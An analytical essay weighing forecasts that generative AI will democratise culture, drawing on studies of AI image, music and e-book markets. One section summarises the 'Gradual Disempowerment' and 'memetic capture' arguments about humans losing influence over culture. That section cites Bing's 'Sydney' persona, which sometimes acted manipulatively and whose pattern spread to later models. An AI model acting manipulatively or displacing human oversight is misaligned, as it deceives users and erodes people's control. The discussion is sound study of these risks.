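Three Google researchers, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), offer a way to check such comparisons in *AI is (not) the new*. They ask where a technology acts (its "site"), on what principle it works there (its "governing logic"), and what physical or computational process carries out that principle (its "technical mechanism"). They then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. The ability to produce thousands of identical texts was a structural consequence of the printing press, while the split in the Catholic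 Church was contingent because it also required translators and sympathetic princes.

Qadri and colleagues apply the framework to library catalogues and encyclopedias, but it also suits the player piano. This is a useful test because the player piano made music easier to get, but Sousa believed it also led fewer people to make music themselves.

| | Player piano | AI song generator |
|---|---|---|
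| **Site** | Music in the home | Music in the home, and the writing of new songs |
| **Governing logic** | Replay music that someone else arranged | Infer a song that fits a request |
| **Technical mechanism** | Holes in a paper roll control the keys | A program generates sound from patterns it learned from recordings |
| **Structural consequence** | A house can have piano music without a pianist | A house can have a new song without a composer or a player |
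| **Contingent consequence** | Whether children still learn the piano | Whether users learn music, and whether anyone else listens |

Sousa warned that a child who can hear music at home without "the slow process of acquiring a technique" will lose interest in practising, and the same concern applies to song generators. His fear that ordinary people would merely choose from what professionals had made applies less well to AI. The Aeolian Company's 1903 catalogue had more than 9,000 rolls, but none was written for an individual buyer. A person with a song generator can have a song about their own sister the same day.

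Even the feared decline in practice would be a contingent consequence of AI, not a structural one. Player pianos and phonographs made it possible to have music without practising, but they didn't force anyone to stop, and generations of guitarists later learned by playing along with records. So these precedents can't show whether AI will lead to more musicians or fewer. Qadri and colleagues admit that people can also dispute which consequences are structural.

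### Whether making was ever closed

Leon Furze, an Australian author and educator, thinks the forecast is based on a problem that hardly existed. Anyone who can use generative AI already has a device and an internet connection, and often pays for a subscription, so they could use other tools instead. Someone with access to Adobe's image generator, Firefly, can also get its drawing program, Illustrator, and the image editor GIMP is free. Jenkins cites a 2005 Pew survey that supports Furze's view. In it, 57% of American teenagers who used the internet had already made some kind of media, such as a blog, a story, artwork or a remix.

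This objection is about access to tools, and it holds if access means having some tool available. But Furze concedes that Illustrator could take a lifetime to master, whereas Firefly needs only a written request. He also says that one person can do the work of a whole band if they can give it enough time and effort. Many people can't give it that much. A parent with two jobs may own a guitar but have no realistic way to record an album.

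In *Should AI Democratize Art?*, the philosopher Boyd (2025) asks whether that kind of obstacle is worth removing. He compares art with basketball, where building courts in places that have none helps people who lacked a fair chance to play, but giving every aspiring professional prosthetics that make them jump higher merely compensates for a lack of skill. He thinks most uses of AI art are like the prosthetics. His analogy depends on competition. Artificial help spoils a basketball game because the players are trying to beat one another, but Lingeswaran was not competing with anyone when he made a picture of his cat.

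Boyd's principle also supports some uses of AI. He favours removing barriers that people face through no fault of their own, and the pain that FACELESS describes is plainly such a barrier. FACELESS also objects to audiences who demand proof of how a work was made, because answering may force an artist to disclose an illness.

Disabled artists do not all share this view. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, four of them disabled, cites research finding that disabled, transgender and non-binary people in the US tend to view AI much more negatively than dominant groups do. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), where a quarter of the participants identified as disabled, artists reported growing pressure from employers and software companies to use generative AI. Neither study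 reports how many disabled people make art with AI.

### Ideas without the labour

Another objection is that the forecast misunderstands creative work. In *Generative AI and Creative Work*, Caramiaux, Crawford and colleagues (2025) examined how online media describe AI in the arts. They ran 18 queries on Google and Bing for pages dated 2020 or later and took the first 90 results for each, which came to 1,720 after they removed duplicates. They discarded academic papers, tutorials and any source with five or fewer articles on the subject, which left 188 articles from 19 sources. They added 19 product descriptions from AI companies' websites, then tagged all the material with 102 codes grouped into five themes.

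The themes are recurring preferences in the coverage: automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, concept over execution, the finished artefact over the process, and quickly learned skills over slowly learned ones. In this view, creativity means having ideas, and the work of carrying them out is a delay. The music company Boomy, for instance, offers original songs "in seconds" to people who have never made music. Altman's remarks about the idea guy, made a year later, closely fit this pattern.

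Caramiaux and colleagues also found that most of the voices belonged to journalists and technology companies, and few to artists. Their method probably exaggerates this imbalance. The search terms included "products", "innovations" and "companies", and requiring a minimum number of articles would exclude an artist who had written one essay on a personal blog. They acknowledge that their selection and reading were partly subjective. The study is better evidence of what companies and the technology press promise than of what artists think or what AI does to their work.

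The promise could still affect who earns a living from art. If clients believe that execution takes seconds, they may pay less for it and expect it sooner, and artists without savings or family money would be the first to leave the profession. Caramiaux and colleagues warn that "democratisation" could in this way reserve artistic careers for the privileged. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports a survey that suggests a similar divide. Over half of the creatives surveyed used AI, but use was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk".

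This objection is about access to income, so it barely weakens the claim that more people can make things for pleasure. It is also sometimes reasonable to separate an idea from its execution, since architects rarely lay bricks and composers don't play every part in a symphony. But the objection does weaken Altman's hope that people with ideas will be able to build small businesses on them. If one person can make a game for a few thousand players over a weekend, someone else can make a rival the next weekend, and neither may be able to charge much.

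### Asking and making

Heydon (2026) argues in *The AI Artist Paradox* that people who prompt a generator are not making art. If the generator is only a tool, he says, then a prompt works like a seed number, the starting value for a random process in a computer. Other people designed the process, so they are the artists, and whoever types the prompt is "just the consumer". Boyd similarly says that image generators create on people's behalf more than they help people create.

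Some of the praise for Sora supports doubts about this forecast. In Every's *OpenAI Made Video Creation Effortless*, a member of the publication's team admired Sora's ability to turn a prompt as vague as "Make me a funny video" into a story. Someone who types that prompt has supplied almost none of the ideas in the video.

If Heydon is right, the claim about access to tools fails for most users, because they have gained a service that makes things for them. But his comparison with a seed number is too strong. Changing a seed alters the result in ways nobody intended, while someone who changes "a cat" to "my cat asleep in the sink" gets the change they wanted. How far someone is a maker depends on how much of what matters in the finished work came from them. That is almost nothing for the funny video and a great deal for the images that Bennett Miller selected for his exhibition. Lingeswaran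 supplied Mali as well as the few words he wrote.

Many users are probably most like patrons. The Medici took part in Florentine culture by deciding what the painters they hired should paint and where people would see it. Choosing and sharing count as cultural production too, so a person who generates fifty pictures and posts one has taken part. This supports the forecast that more people will participate, but it somewhat weakens Lessig's hope, because commissioning a song does not teach anyone what playing it would.

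### Signs that more people are making culture

If the forecast is right, the number of people making culture should rise along with the number of works. Counting uploads can't show this, because a thousand songs may come from a thousand people or from one person using an automated script. Researchers would need to find out how many of the makers were new, for example by counting first-time book authors, and whether the newcomers were still making things a year later.

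Sora is an early and discouraging example. Altman's figure of 30-something percent came from its first days, when the app was a novelty and its users were probably unusually keen. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites data showing that new downloads fell by 32% between November and December 2025. According to The Decoder, the app reached about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the app's closure on 24 March 2026, about six months after the launch. The closure is weak evidence about demand, because video was expensive to generate and OpenAI wanted the computing power for other products. The loss of users is better evidence, but people went on making billions of images elsewhere, so they may only have tired of one app.

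Jenkins's list suggests other things to measure, such as whether newcomers show their work to anyone, get replies and help one another improve. If people never share most of the pictures they generate, few of the many new users have joined a culture. If the argument that generative AI helps disabled makers is sound, disabled people should make up a growing share of those who finish and show work, and some of them should be people who had given up or never started.

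Researchers could also test Sousa's fear by following beginners who start with a song generator and comparing them with similar people who don't, to see which group is more likely to take up an instrument. Lessig's hope depends on at least some of the generator users wanting to play the songs themselves.

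## The forecasts that turn on who controls culture

Hoel worries because works have become so easy to make, and Altman is hopeful for the same reason. Other writers think this ease matters less than who decides which tools exist, what they are allowed to make and whose work reaches an audience. Some of them focus on ownership and expect AI to strengthen a few companies that already dominate culture. Others fear that people in general, company directors included, will lose their influence over culture. Both fears could come true even if art still matters to people, who could love the songs they hear, and even make some, but have little say over where their culture is going.

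### The culture industry

The argument about ownership goes back to Adorno and Horkheimer, two German philosophers in wartime exile in California. *The Culture Industry* (1944) described film, radio and magazines as a single system that "impresses the same stamp on everything". Executives explained the sameness technically, saying that a few studios had to make standard goods to supply millions of people. Adorno and Horkheimer blamed the economic power of the owners, not "a law of movement in technology as such". They gave the same explanation for why radio turned everyone into a listener and nobody had developed a way for listeners to answer, as both parties can on a telephone.

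By their account, the industry avoided risks and then disguised how little its products differed. Film-makers distrusted any manuscript that was not backed by a bestseller. Market researchers sorted consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on charts, and studios offered each group its own grade of film. Scouts and studio competitions recruited talented amateurs into the system, so these amateurs did not threaten it. This bears on Altman's hopes for people with ideas, because having more makers would not necessarily make them more independent.

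Adorno and Horkheimer used the phrase "mass culture" in their drafts. Adorno later explained in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* that they dropped it because it suggested a culture that ordinary people had created for themselves.

Cinema-goers in 1944 had favourites, preferring Donald Duck to Betty Boop, unlike the bored viewers Hoel describes. For Adorno and Horkheimer this approval "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it", because the industry had shaped the tastes it satisfied. They are probably partly right, but this makes their thesis very hard to refute, since they can count full cinemas as evidence of the industry's power and would hardly count empty ones as evidence against it. They also considered jazz another standardised product, which suggests that they could miss originality in a form they disliked.

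Another part of their account is easier to check. They thought German theatres, orchestras and museums had kept some independence because states and cities protected them from the market. If they were right, the way a society pays for artists' time should affect how varied its art is, whatever tools the artists use.

### From studios to platforms

In *Make it new?*, an essay for the Australian magazine Overland, McAvan (2023) argued that AI strengthens trends that began long before it, including the growing insecurity of work in the arts. McAvan credits post-war welfare states and cheap education with letting working people become artists, and names John Lennon, David Bowie and Brian Eno as products of the British art schools. So many musicians lived on unemployment benefit that "rock 'n' roll" became rhyming slang for the dole. Tuition fees and benefit cuts have since narrowed the field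 to people with other means of support.

Platforms such as Spotify and Netflix, which stand between makers and audiences, contributed the other trend. They sort works into ever finer categories, from "Scandi crime drama" to "lo-fi beats to chill to", but McAvan thinks the sorting turns everything into interchangeable "content". Adorno and Horkheimer made a similar point about grades of film.

Generative AI adds to the insecurity by taking over paid work such as backing music, marketing images and routine articles. McAvan concedes that most of this work is bad art, if it is art at all, but it pays the rent while people develop the skill to make something better. On this argument, software that helps beginners make a first song may also remove the jobs that would have supported them through their first ten years.

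McAvan, much like Hoel, also claims that AI only recombines existing work, but the argument about ownership doesn't depend on that claim. Even a highly inventive model could put musicians out of work and leave its owner in control of the results.

McAvan recommends that artists turn to live performance, small pressings and works made for one place, which a generator cannot reproduce. McAvan also proposes that governments ban the generators, or at least nationalise them, arguing that everyone should share the proceeds of a common heritage. Nationalisation would redirect the profits, but a ministry might give artists no more say than a company does. The German institutions that Adorno and Horkheimer praised combined public funding with considerable freedom from the funders.

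A newer version of the argument compares AI companies to feudal landlords. Horvath (2026), in *Latent-surrealism*, borrows the term "techno-feudalism" from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Companies train their models on work that people shared openly online, then rent access back to them, often after a free period that makes users dependent. People making videos with Sora had no say when OpenAI decided to close it, whereas a guitar still plays if its maker goes out of business. The studios of 1944 owned the cameras and cinemas but still had to hire people to write the films. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) describes the wider change as a move from automating the reproduction of culture to automating its generation.

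Defenders of AI can use this history against AI's critics. *Dream machine* (2026) points out that the Hollywood studios, record companies and publishers now championing artists' rights grew rich through opaque accounting and predatory contracts. Adorno and Horkheimer would have agreed about the studios. But bad treatment by the old gatekeepers doesn't show that the new ones will treat artists better, and many artists now have to deal with both.

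### What the owners allow

The Serbian artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2024) argues in *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI* that companies decide what is "allowed" in an artwork when they filter users' requests and the models' results. They do this to prevent abuse and protect users, but they choose the criteria according to their own interests. A strict filter on gore could block anything like Goya's *Saturn Devouring His Son*. OpenAI also decided alone that its rule on styles would protect living artists but not their studios.

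Owners also choose the training data. Grba notes that most of it comes from large websites where dominant cultures supply most of the material and moderators have already removed some of the rest. Users then post the generated pictures online, where developers collect them to train the next model. Horvath describes how this affects Hassan Ragab, an Egyptian-born architect who makes images of imaginary buildings with AI. When he asks for Pharaonic or Islamic architecture, the results drift towards Western forms. Ragab made art out of the distortion, but he could not correct it at the source.

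Besides subscriptions, popular art tools bring companies publicity, free testing and data for further training. *The Shady Light of Art Automation* (Grba, 2025) traces the corporate use of art to make computers seem welcome back to the late 1950s. Grba also rejects the claim that AI democratises art, partly because democracy is a way of governing a group, while making art is individual and competitive. That definition of democracy is reasonable, but a group could govern the tools' filters and training data, which users of commercial tools don't currently do.

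One of Grba's examples is awkward for the ownership argument. In the 1990s the artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid hired polling companies in fourteen countries to ask people what they liked in a painting, then painted the results. The "most wanted" pictures were realistic autumn landscapes with people and animals, and the "least wanted" were small geometric abstractions. Grba takes the project as a satire on the belief that markets can make art democratic. But averaging people's preferences produced kitsch without a monopoly forcing it on anyone, so a co-operatively owned model might produce plenty of it too. Adorno and Horkheimer would answer that the culture industry had already shaped those preferences.

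### What downloadable models change

The most practical reply to the ownership argument is that nobody has to rent access to a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a suitable computer can download them, run the model at home and alter it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains LoRA, the usual way of altering an image model. The user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers on pictures they choose, such as pictures of cows to make the model better at generating cows. Flux, a downloadable image model, came out in August 2024, and by January 2025 people had published almost 1,000 LoRA variants of it on the sharing site Hugging Face.

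*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people who run their own models. Users' reasons for doing so matched the complaints above. They wanted to own something permanently, avoid censorship and depend less on companies they distrusted. A downloaded model does give them this, because its developer can't shut down a saved copy the way OpenAI closed Sora, or add a filter to it.

There is also good evidence that influence over such models has spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. The release of Stable Diffusion then drew in many hobbyists and online groups, and the share of developers outside the top twenty eventually rose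 from 20% to more than half. That figure credits downloads of an altered model to the original model's developer, so the rise can't be explained by many people altering one company's model.

The study measures shares of downloadable models only, so it doesn't show that the companies with closed models have lost ground. It also doesn't show that people made anything with the models they downloaded. Longpre and colleagues see signs of renewed concentration, this time around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Openness about training data has declined too. Models whose developers disclosed whether their data was available fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A user can therefore have complete control over a model's settings without knowing whose pictures it was trained on.

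Users also depend on what large developers choose to build, since few hobbyists can afford to train a large model from scratch. One forum member in *Open AI in the Wild* complained that only one downloadable model was good at Finnish, and it was too big for most home computers. Community workshops that train a model on their members' own material depend less on these developers, but most people who download a model start with one that a company built.

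Communities can also be bad owners. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examines CivitAI, a site where people share altered image models, and argues that its design and customs can make it more tolerant of abuse and less welcoming to some users. The lack of filters that some members value may drive others away.

The reply therefore works best against Horvath and Grba, who are concerned with the tools, and much less well against McAvan. A private copy of Stable Diffusion doesn't give an illustrator an audience or an income, and clients can download the model too.

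### When culture stops needing people

In all of these arguments, somebody is in charge, even if it is the wrong somebody. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider how people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any company or AI system setting out to take it. By culture they mean beliefs, values and customs as well as art. They treat these as "variants" that compete to spread, much as genes do, and their argument runs as follows:

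1. A song, custom or idea has always needed people to make it, remember it and pass it on.
2. This favoured variants that helped the people who held them, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes. It also limited the damage, because a custom that ruined its community lost the people who practised it.
3. People have also steered culture on purpose, through teaching, criticism and decisions about what to publish.
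4. Earlier inventions such as the printing press changed how culture spread but could not do without people. AI could eventually take over the making, spreading and choosing of works.
5. As it does so, a variant can succeed because AI systems handle it easily or because it holds people's attention, even if it does them no good. Variants can also change faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

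Nobody has to be forced into this. AI companions provide patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and generated stories are cheap and can suit one person's tastes exactly. Once enough of social life happens through AI, anyone who avoids AI misses out.

Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney" as an early example of the fifth step. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality of that name. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text. But at that stage, humans were still selecting which patterns spread. People did most of the spreading because they found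 Sydney fascinating, and developers then trained their models not to imitate it.

The mild version of their forecast is pessimistic but very different from Hoel's. They imagine "human-oriented culture flourishing more than ever before" even as it becomes marginal. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider circulation than ever, although their cultures have relatively little influence in the states around them. The works still mean a great deal to the people who make them. In the extreme version, AI systems make culture mainly for one another, people can no longer follow it, and a destructive ideology can survive without living believers.

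The second step probably overstates how safe the past was. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China without destroying the society that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was weak and that harmful customs often survived because they also offered some benefit, but they add that losing even a weak limit would be a serious loss.

The extreme version also depends on the rest of the paper. As long as people pay for films and songs, companies have a reason to please them, so culture could stop serving people altogether only if they had also lost their economic power. The mild version requires much less. Musicians and video-makers already adapt their work to recommendation software, and a company can profit from holding people's attention whether or not they are glad of it afterwards.

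### Memetic capture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the cultural part of this argument. The name comes from "meme", Richard Dawkins's word for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. In memetic capture, AI gradually displaces the ways communities make, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that anything has happened. Sahoo identifies three mechanisms.

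Production displacement occurs when AI-made works win audiences because they are cheaper and more personal, so human makers lose income and reach. A café that generates its background music instead of licensing songs is a small example.

Selection displacement occurs when software determines which works and ideas people come across. Sahoo's example is social media, where recommendation systems promoted divisive posts because those posts kept people engaged. Researchers disagree about how much this changed people's politics, but the systems selected much of what people saw.

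In participation displacement, AI replaces people in the conversations that help form tastes and values. AI companions, tutors and therapists can take the roles of friends, teachers and opponents. Someone who discusses a new album with a companion app still has the album and chose it freely, but no other person hears what they thought of it. Sahoo considers this the most profound of the mechanisms. It is also the one that counting AI-made songs would miss.

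Sahoo thinks cultural loss is harder to notice than losing a job or a vote, because culture shapes what people want, so a change in the culture feels to them like changing their own minds. This argument has the same weakness as Adorno and Horkheimer's remark about the approving public, since people's contentment counts as evidence that something is wrong. But Sahoo does propose measurements that don't depend on asking people whether they are content.

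The main one is a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Production** is 1 minus the AI-made share of people's attention, averaged across the arts. If AI accounted for 30% of listening and 10% of viewing, and the two counted equally, the score would be 0.8.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what to show people that a human being meaningfully oversees, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
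- **Participation** is the share of social time that people spend with other people and not with AI.
- **Diversity** is the variety of AI-made works divided by the variety of human-made ones, with a maximum of 1.

Citizens' assemblies would set the weights, and regulators would have to follow their decisions. Organisers would choose members by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities. The rules could let a community keep its material out of training data, make AI companies share licensing revenue with human artists, and forbid companion apps from exploiting loneliness. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, and an international body would stop companies from moving to the most lenient country.

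The index would be useful even without the rest, but its diversity score could rise without any improvement if human-made culture became more uniform. Sahoo acknowledges this and wants the assemblies to reset the baseline. Approval before release is a bigger worry because it would give public bodies power over what kinds of art people can make. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state strong enough to protect culture from AI would also have great power over how its citizens see the world. Their own proposals include measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and encouraging norms that favour human agency. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

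If a fully informed assembly voted for more AI, Sahoo would respect the vote. Sahoo admits that this leaves a tension "without clean resolution".

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, and there is almost no resistance. Past reactions to new technology suggest otherwise: English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also cites the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people try to restore a freedom they feel is threatened. He expects the United States, Europe and China to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ,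 which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

The criticism is fair about emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that nobody can predict how a larger conflict would end. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but less reason to think that resistance would succeed.

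The writers' strike won a contract under which studios could not require writers to use AI. It worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence, which would make strikes less effective. Audiences can also apply pressure by refusing to watch, and voters by electing a government that regulates, as long as companies want their money and politicians want their votes.

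Reactance also requires people to feel they are losing something. An illustrator whose commissions stop knows it within a month, but a person who talks to a companion app every evening may feel that life has improved. Jedlička himself expects some of these people to campaign on AI's behalf. People are therefore most likely to resist production displacement, where the losers can see what has happened and many already belong to unions, and least likely to resist participation displacement.

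## What cheap writing tools did to the book market

Amazon's e-book store is a good place to start testing these forecasts. Text generators could write long passages early on, Amazon lets almost anyone publish without an editor's approval, and outsiders can see roughly how many people read the books.

An influx of weak books can help readers even if it lowers average quality, because nobody knows in advance which books will succeed, so more books mean more chances of a good one. If publishers could tell, they would already have accepted every manuscript worth reading, and any additional books would be rejects. Suppose a reader would love 20 of this year's 1,000 new novels. AI then adds 2,000 more, of which she would love 10. The share of novels she would love falls from 2% to 1%, but the number rises from 20 to 30.

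### A formula for what readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, turn this idea into an estimate of consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay. In the simplest version of their model, the surplus from a set of books is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^quality)

"Quality" here means whatever makes people buy a book, which may have little to do with literary merit. Σ adds up e^quality for all the books, and the 1 stands for buying none of them. The natural logarithm, ln, makes an extra book worth less when readers already have plenty to choose from.

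If 100 human-written books contribute 0.01 each, their total is 1 and the surplus is ln(1 + 1), or 0.693. Adding 150 AI books that contribute 0.001 each raises the total to 1.15 and the surplus to ln(1 + 1.15), or 0.765. The number of titles has gone up by 150% and the surplus by about 10%.

In this formula, an extra book can never make readers worse off, because e^quality is always above zero. Reimers and Waldfogel report that AI books raised surplus, but the formula guarantees a gain however bad the books are, so only the size of the gain is a finding. The formula also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through bad books to find a good one.

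### Ten million e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon for new English-language e-books in 30 categories, month by month from 2020 to 2025, and counted just over ten million. They drew a random sample of 331,360 and weighted it to represent the whole. They measured a book's success by the number of ratings it had received by April 2026, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Ratings are a reasonable stand-in for sales because, in older Amazon data, the two had a correlation of about 0.6 once a book had been out for seven months.

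To identify AI text, the study ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and counted a book as an AI book if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. Detectors make mistakes, but Pangram flagged almost nothing published before 2023, and from then on the share it flagged closely tracked the growth in releases, which suggests that it worked well here.

Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. AI books made up 23% of new titles in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Releases grew most in some kinds of non-fiction. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, they grew 9.1-fold in travel and 5.3-fold in self-help, but only 1.3-fold in literature and fiction.

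Amazon disputes the tripling. It told the New York Times that its internal figures did not show that much growth, but would not share them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). Counts of ISBNs, the identification numbers that publishers register for their books, show no surge either and fell between 2023 and 2024, but many people who self-publish e-books never register one. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* does report strong growth in self-published titles in the United States, from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025. AI may not account for all of the increase since 2020. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, monthly releases had already risen from at most 100,000 in mid-2021 to about 120,000 by late 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

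AI books had far fewer readers. They received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month, and their ratings were about 0.2 stars lower. Human-written books received about as many ratings per title as before, so the AI books account for the fall in the average number of ratings.

The top 200 new books in each category and month were no more popular than the top 200 before AI. Below that, the book at each rank had more readers than the book at the same rank before AI. In the January version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the median book ranked 100th for its category and month sells 686 copies in five years, and the median book ranked 1,000th sells 57. AI therefore mainly gave readers more of the kind of book that sells a few hundred copies at best.

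In their main calculation, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The result depends on how willing readers are to swap one book for another. If books are less interchangeable than Reimers and Waldfogel assumed, the 2025 gain is 9.8%, and if they are much more interchangeable, it is 3.2%. These percentages cover only new releases, but readers can also choose from everything published earlier, so the gain relative to all the books on offer must be a good deal smaller.

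### From "a quarter to a half" to "only modestly"

The estimate has shrunk since the paper first appeared. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus "by a quarter to a half". They had not yet used a detector, so they compared all books from 2020–2022 with all books from 2023–2025. To simulate a lasting boom, they drew books at random from the later period until they had two or three times as many as in the earlier one. Doubling the number of books raised surplus by 24%, and tripling it raised surplus by 53%. Without any increase, surplus would have fallen by 13%, because the average book had become less popular.

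That method multiplied the human-written books along with the AI ones. The detector later showed that about 60% of the releases of 2023–2025 were human-written, so the tripled market would have contained roughly 80% more human-written books than the market before AI. In fact, the number of human-written books grew by only about a tenth. In May, Reimers and Waldfogel could separate the two groups, so they compared each year's full list of releases with the human-written books alone. This comparison, which produced the 7%, isolates what AI added much better.

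The current abstract, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), gives no percentage and states that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". Reimers and Waldfogel do not explain there why they dropped the figure. They had already called the gain modest in May, so this may be a change of emphasis, and 7% is still their most recent figure for it. Replacing "quality" with "usage" in the title is an improvement, since a count of ratings shows how many people read a book but is weak evidence of how good it was.

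### Who the new authors are

Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrower categories, such as women sleuths and US travel, to see who was using AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published earlier. Within the earlier group, the share was lowest for those whose previous books had done best.

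Differences between authors explain most of the gap in popularity between AI and human-written books. Across all authors in these categories, AI books from 2025 drew about 78% fewer ratings than human-written ones. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and human-written books by the same author, the gap was about 29%. Even that figure may overstate how much AI harms a book, because authors might use it for the projects they care about least.

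The overall gap has been narrowing, which Reimers and Waldfogel attribute partly to better software, but their evidence for this is weak. The difference between books by the same author shrank only from 35% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, and the margin of error on each figure is larger than the change. Most of the narrowing seems to have come from better authors starting to use AI.

Some of the newcomers publish hundreds of books. Until 2022, the tenth most prolific author in the eight categories published about 20 books a year, but by 2025 the figure had passed 100. One author who started in 2024 or 2025 had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total. Krass describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on Amazon and tries to add ten a week, though some have never sold a copy.

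Others were already professionals. Before using AI, Coral Hart wrote 10 to 12 romance novels a year. With it, she published more than 200 in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book. She earned six figures, according to The Decoder's *human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. One of her programs wrote a novel in about 45 minutes while she gave an interview on Zoom.

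Brett Schickler is closer to the "idea guy" Altman praises. He was a salesman in Rochester, New York, who had dreamed of being an author but never expected to become one. After he learned about ChatGPT, "the idea of writing a book finally seemed possible", he said in *ChatGPT-written books are flooding Amazon*, a February 2023 Reuters story published in the South China Morning Post.

It is hard to say how many of the new authors resemble Schickler. Researchers who rely on the names on book covers could count one person with 21 new pen names as 21 new authors. The rise in debuts is therefore good evidence of new names but weaker evidence that more people are writing.

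### Fourteen thousand novels

What helps readers could hurt authors through market dilution, a fall in sales, income or attention per work because works are added faster than demand grows. Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University, Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan and their colleagues looked for this effect in a study released in July 2026.

The study covers 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales estimates and prices. The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram and classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. They left out books that had hardly sold, so the sample contains few titles like the ones Johns couldn't sell.

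Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the titles, 12% of the copies sold around launch and 11% of the revenue. On average, they earned about half as much per title as other books. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI-written.

Some AI books sold very well. Novels with no detected AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales positions in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, but about 63% where AI books were most common. Customers spent $643,000 in a year on the best-selling AI novel, which had 80,431 sales, and $1.7 million on eight titles under one author's name, before Amazon took its share.

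Output was also concentrated, though less than one might expect. Most authors who tried AI did not publish more afterwards. Among the 385 who released further AI books, 287 increased their monthly output, and the most productive quarter of the group wrote about 60% of those books. The real concentration is probably higher, because the researchers could not link pen names belonging to the same person.

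Chakrabarty and his colleagues conclude that AI reshaped the market "without competing on quality at all", through volume alone. The best-sellers they report make this hard to accept. A novel that sells 80,000 copies is giving many readers something they want, and one such book outsold all 200 of Hart's. Volume doesn't explain sales like these, though it may explain the pressure at the bottom of the market.

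They also asked whether successful AI novels borrow more from existing books. They looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. An example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". Such expressions covered 45% of the text in the 50 best-selling AI novels, 38% in the 50 best-selling novels without AI, and 19% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

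The overlap was higher among AI novels that earned more. Human-written novels showed no clear trend of this kind, though the difference between the two trends was borderline statistically significant. These overlaps don't prove that an AI novel copied from a particular book. Google's collection may itself contain AI-written books, so some matches could be between two AI novels. And the 38% overlap in human-written best-sellers suggests that readers of these genres don't much mind familiar phrases.

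### Why the biggest number is the weakest evidence

According to Krass, the cumulative catalogue in this study grew 38-fold between January 2023 and March 2026, while quarterly sales grew 7-fold. The catalogue figure exaggerates the growth in supply because the sample excludes everything published before January 2023, so its catalogue starts almost from nothing. If authors had released the same number of books in each of the 13 quarters, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold. The remaining growth is real, and means the average quarter brought about three times as many new books as the first.

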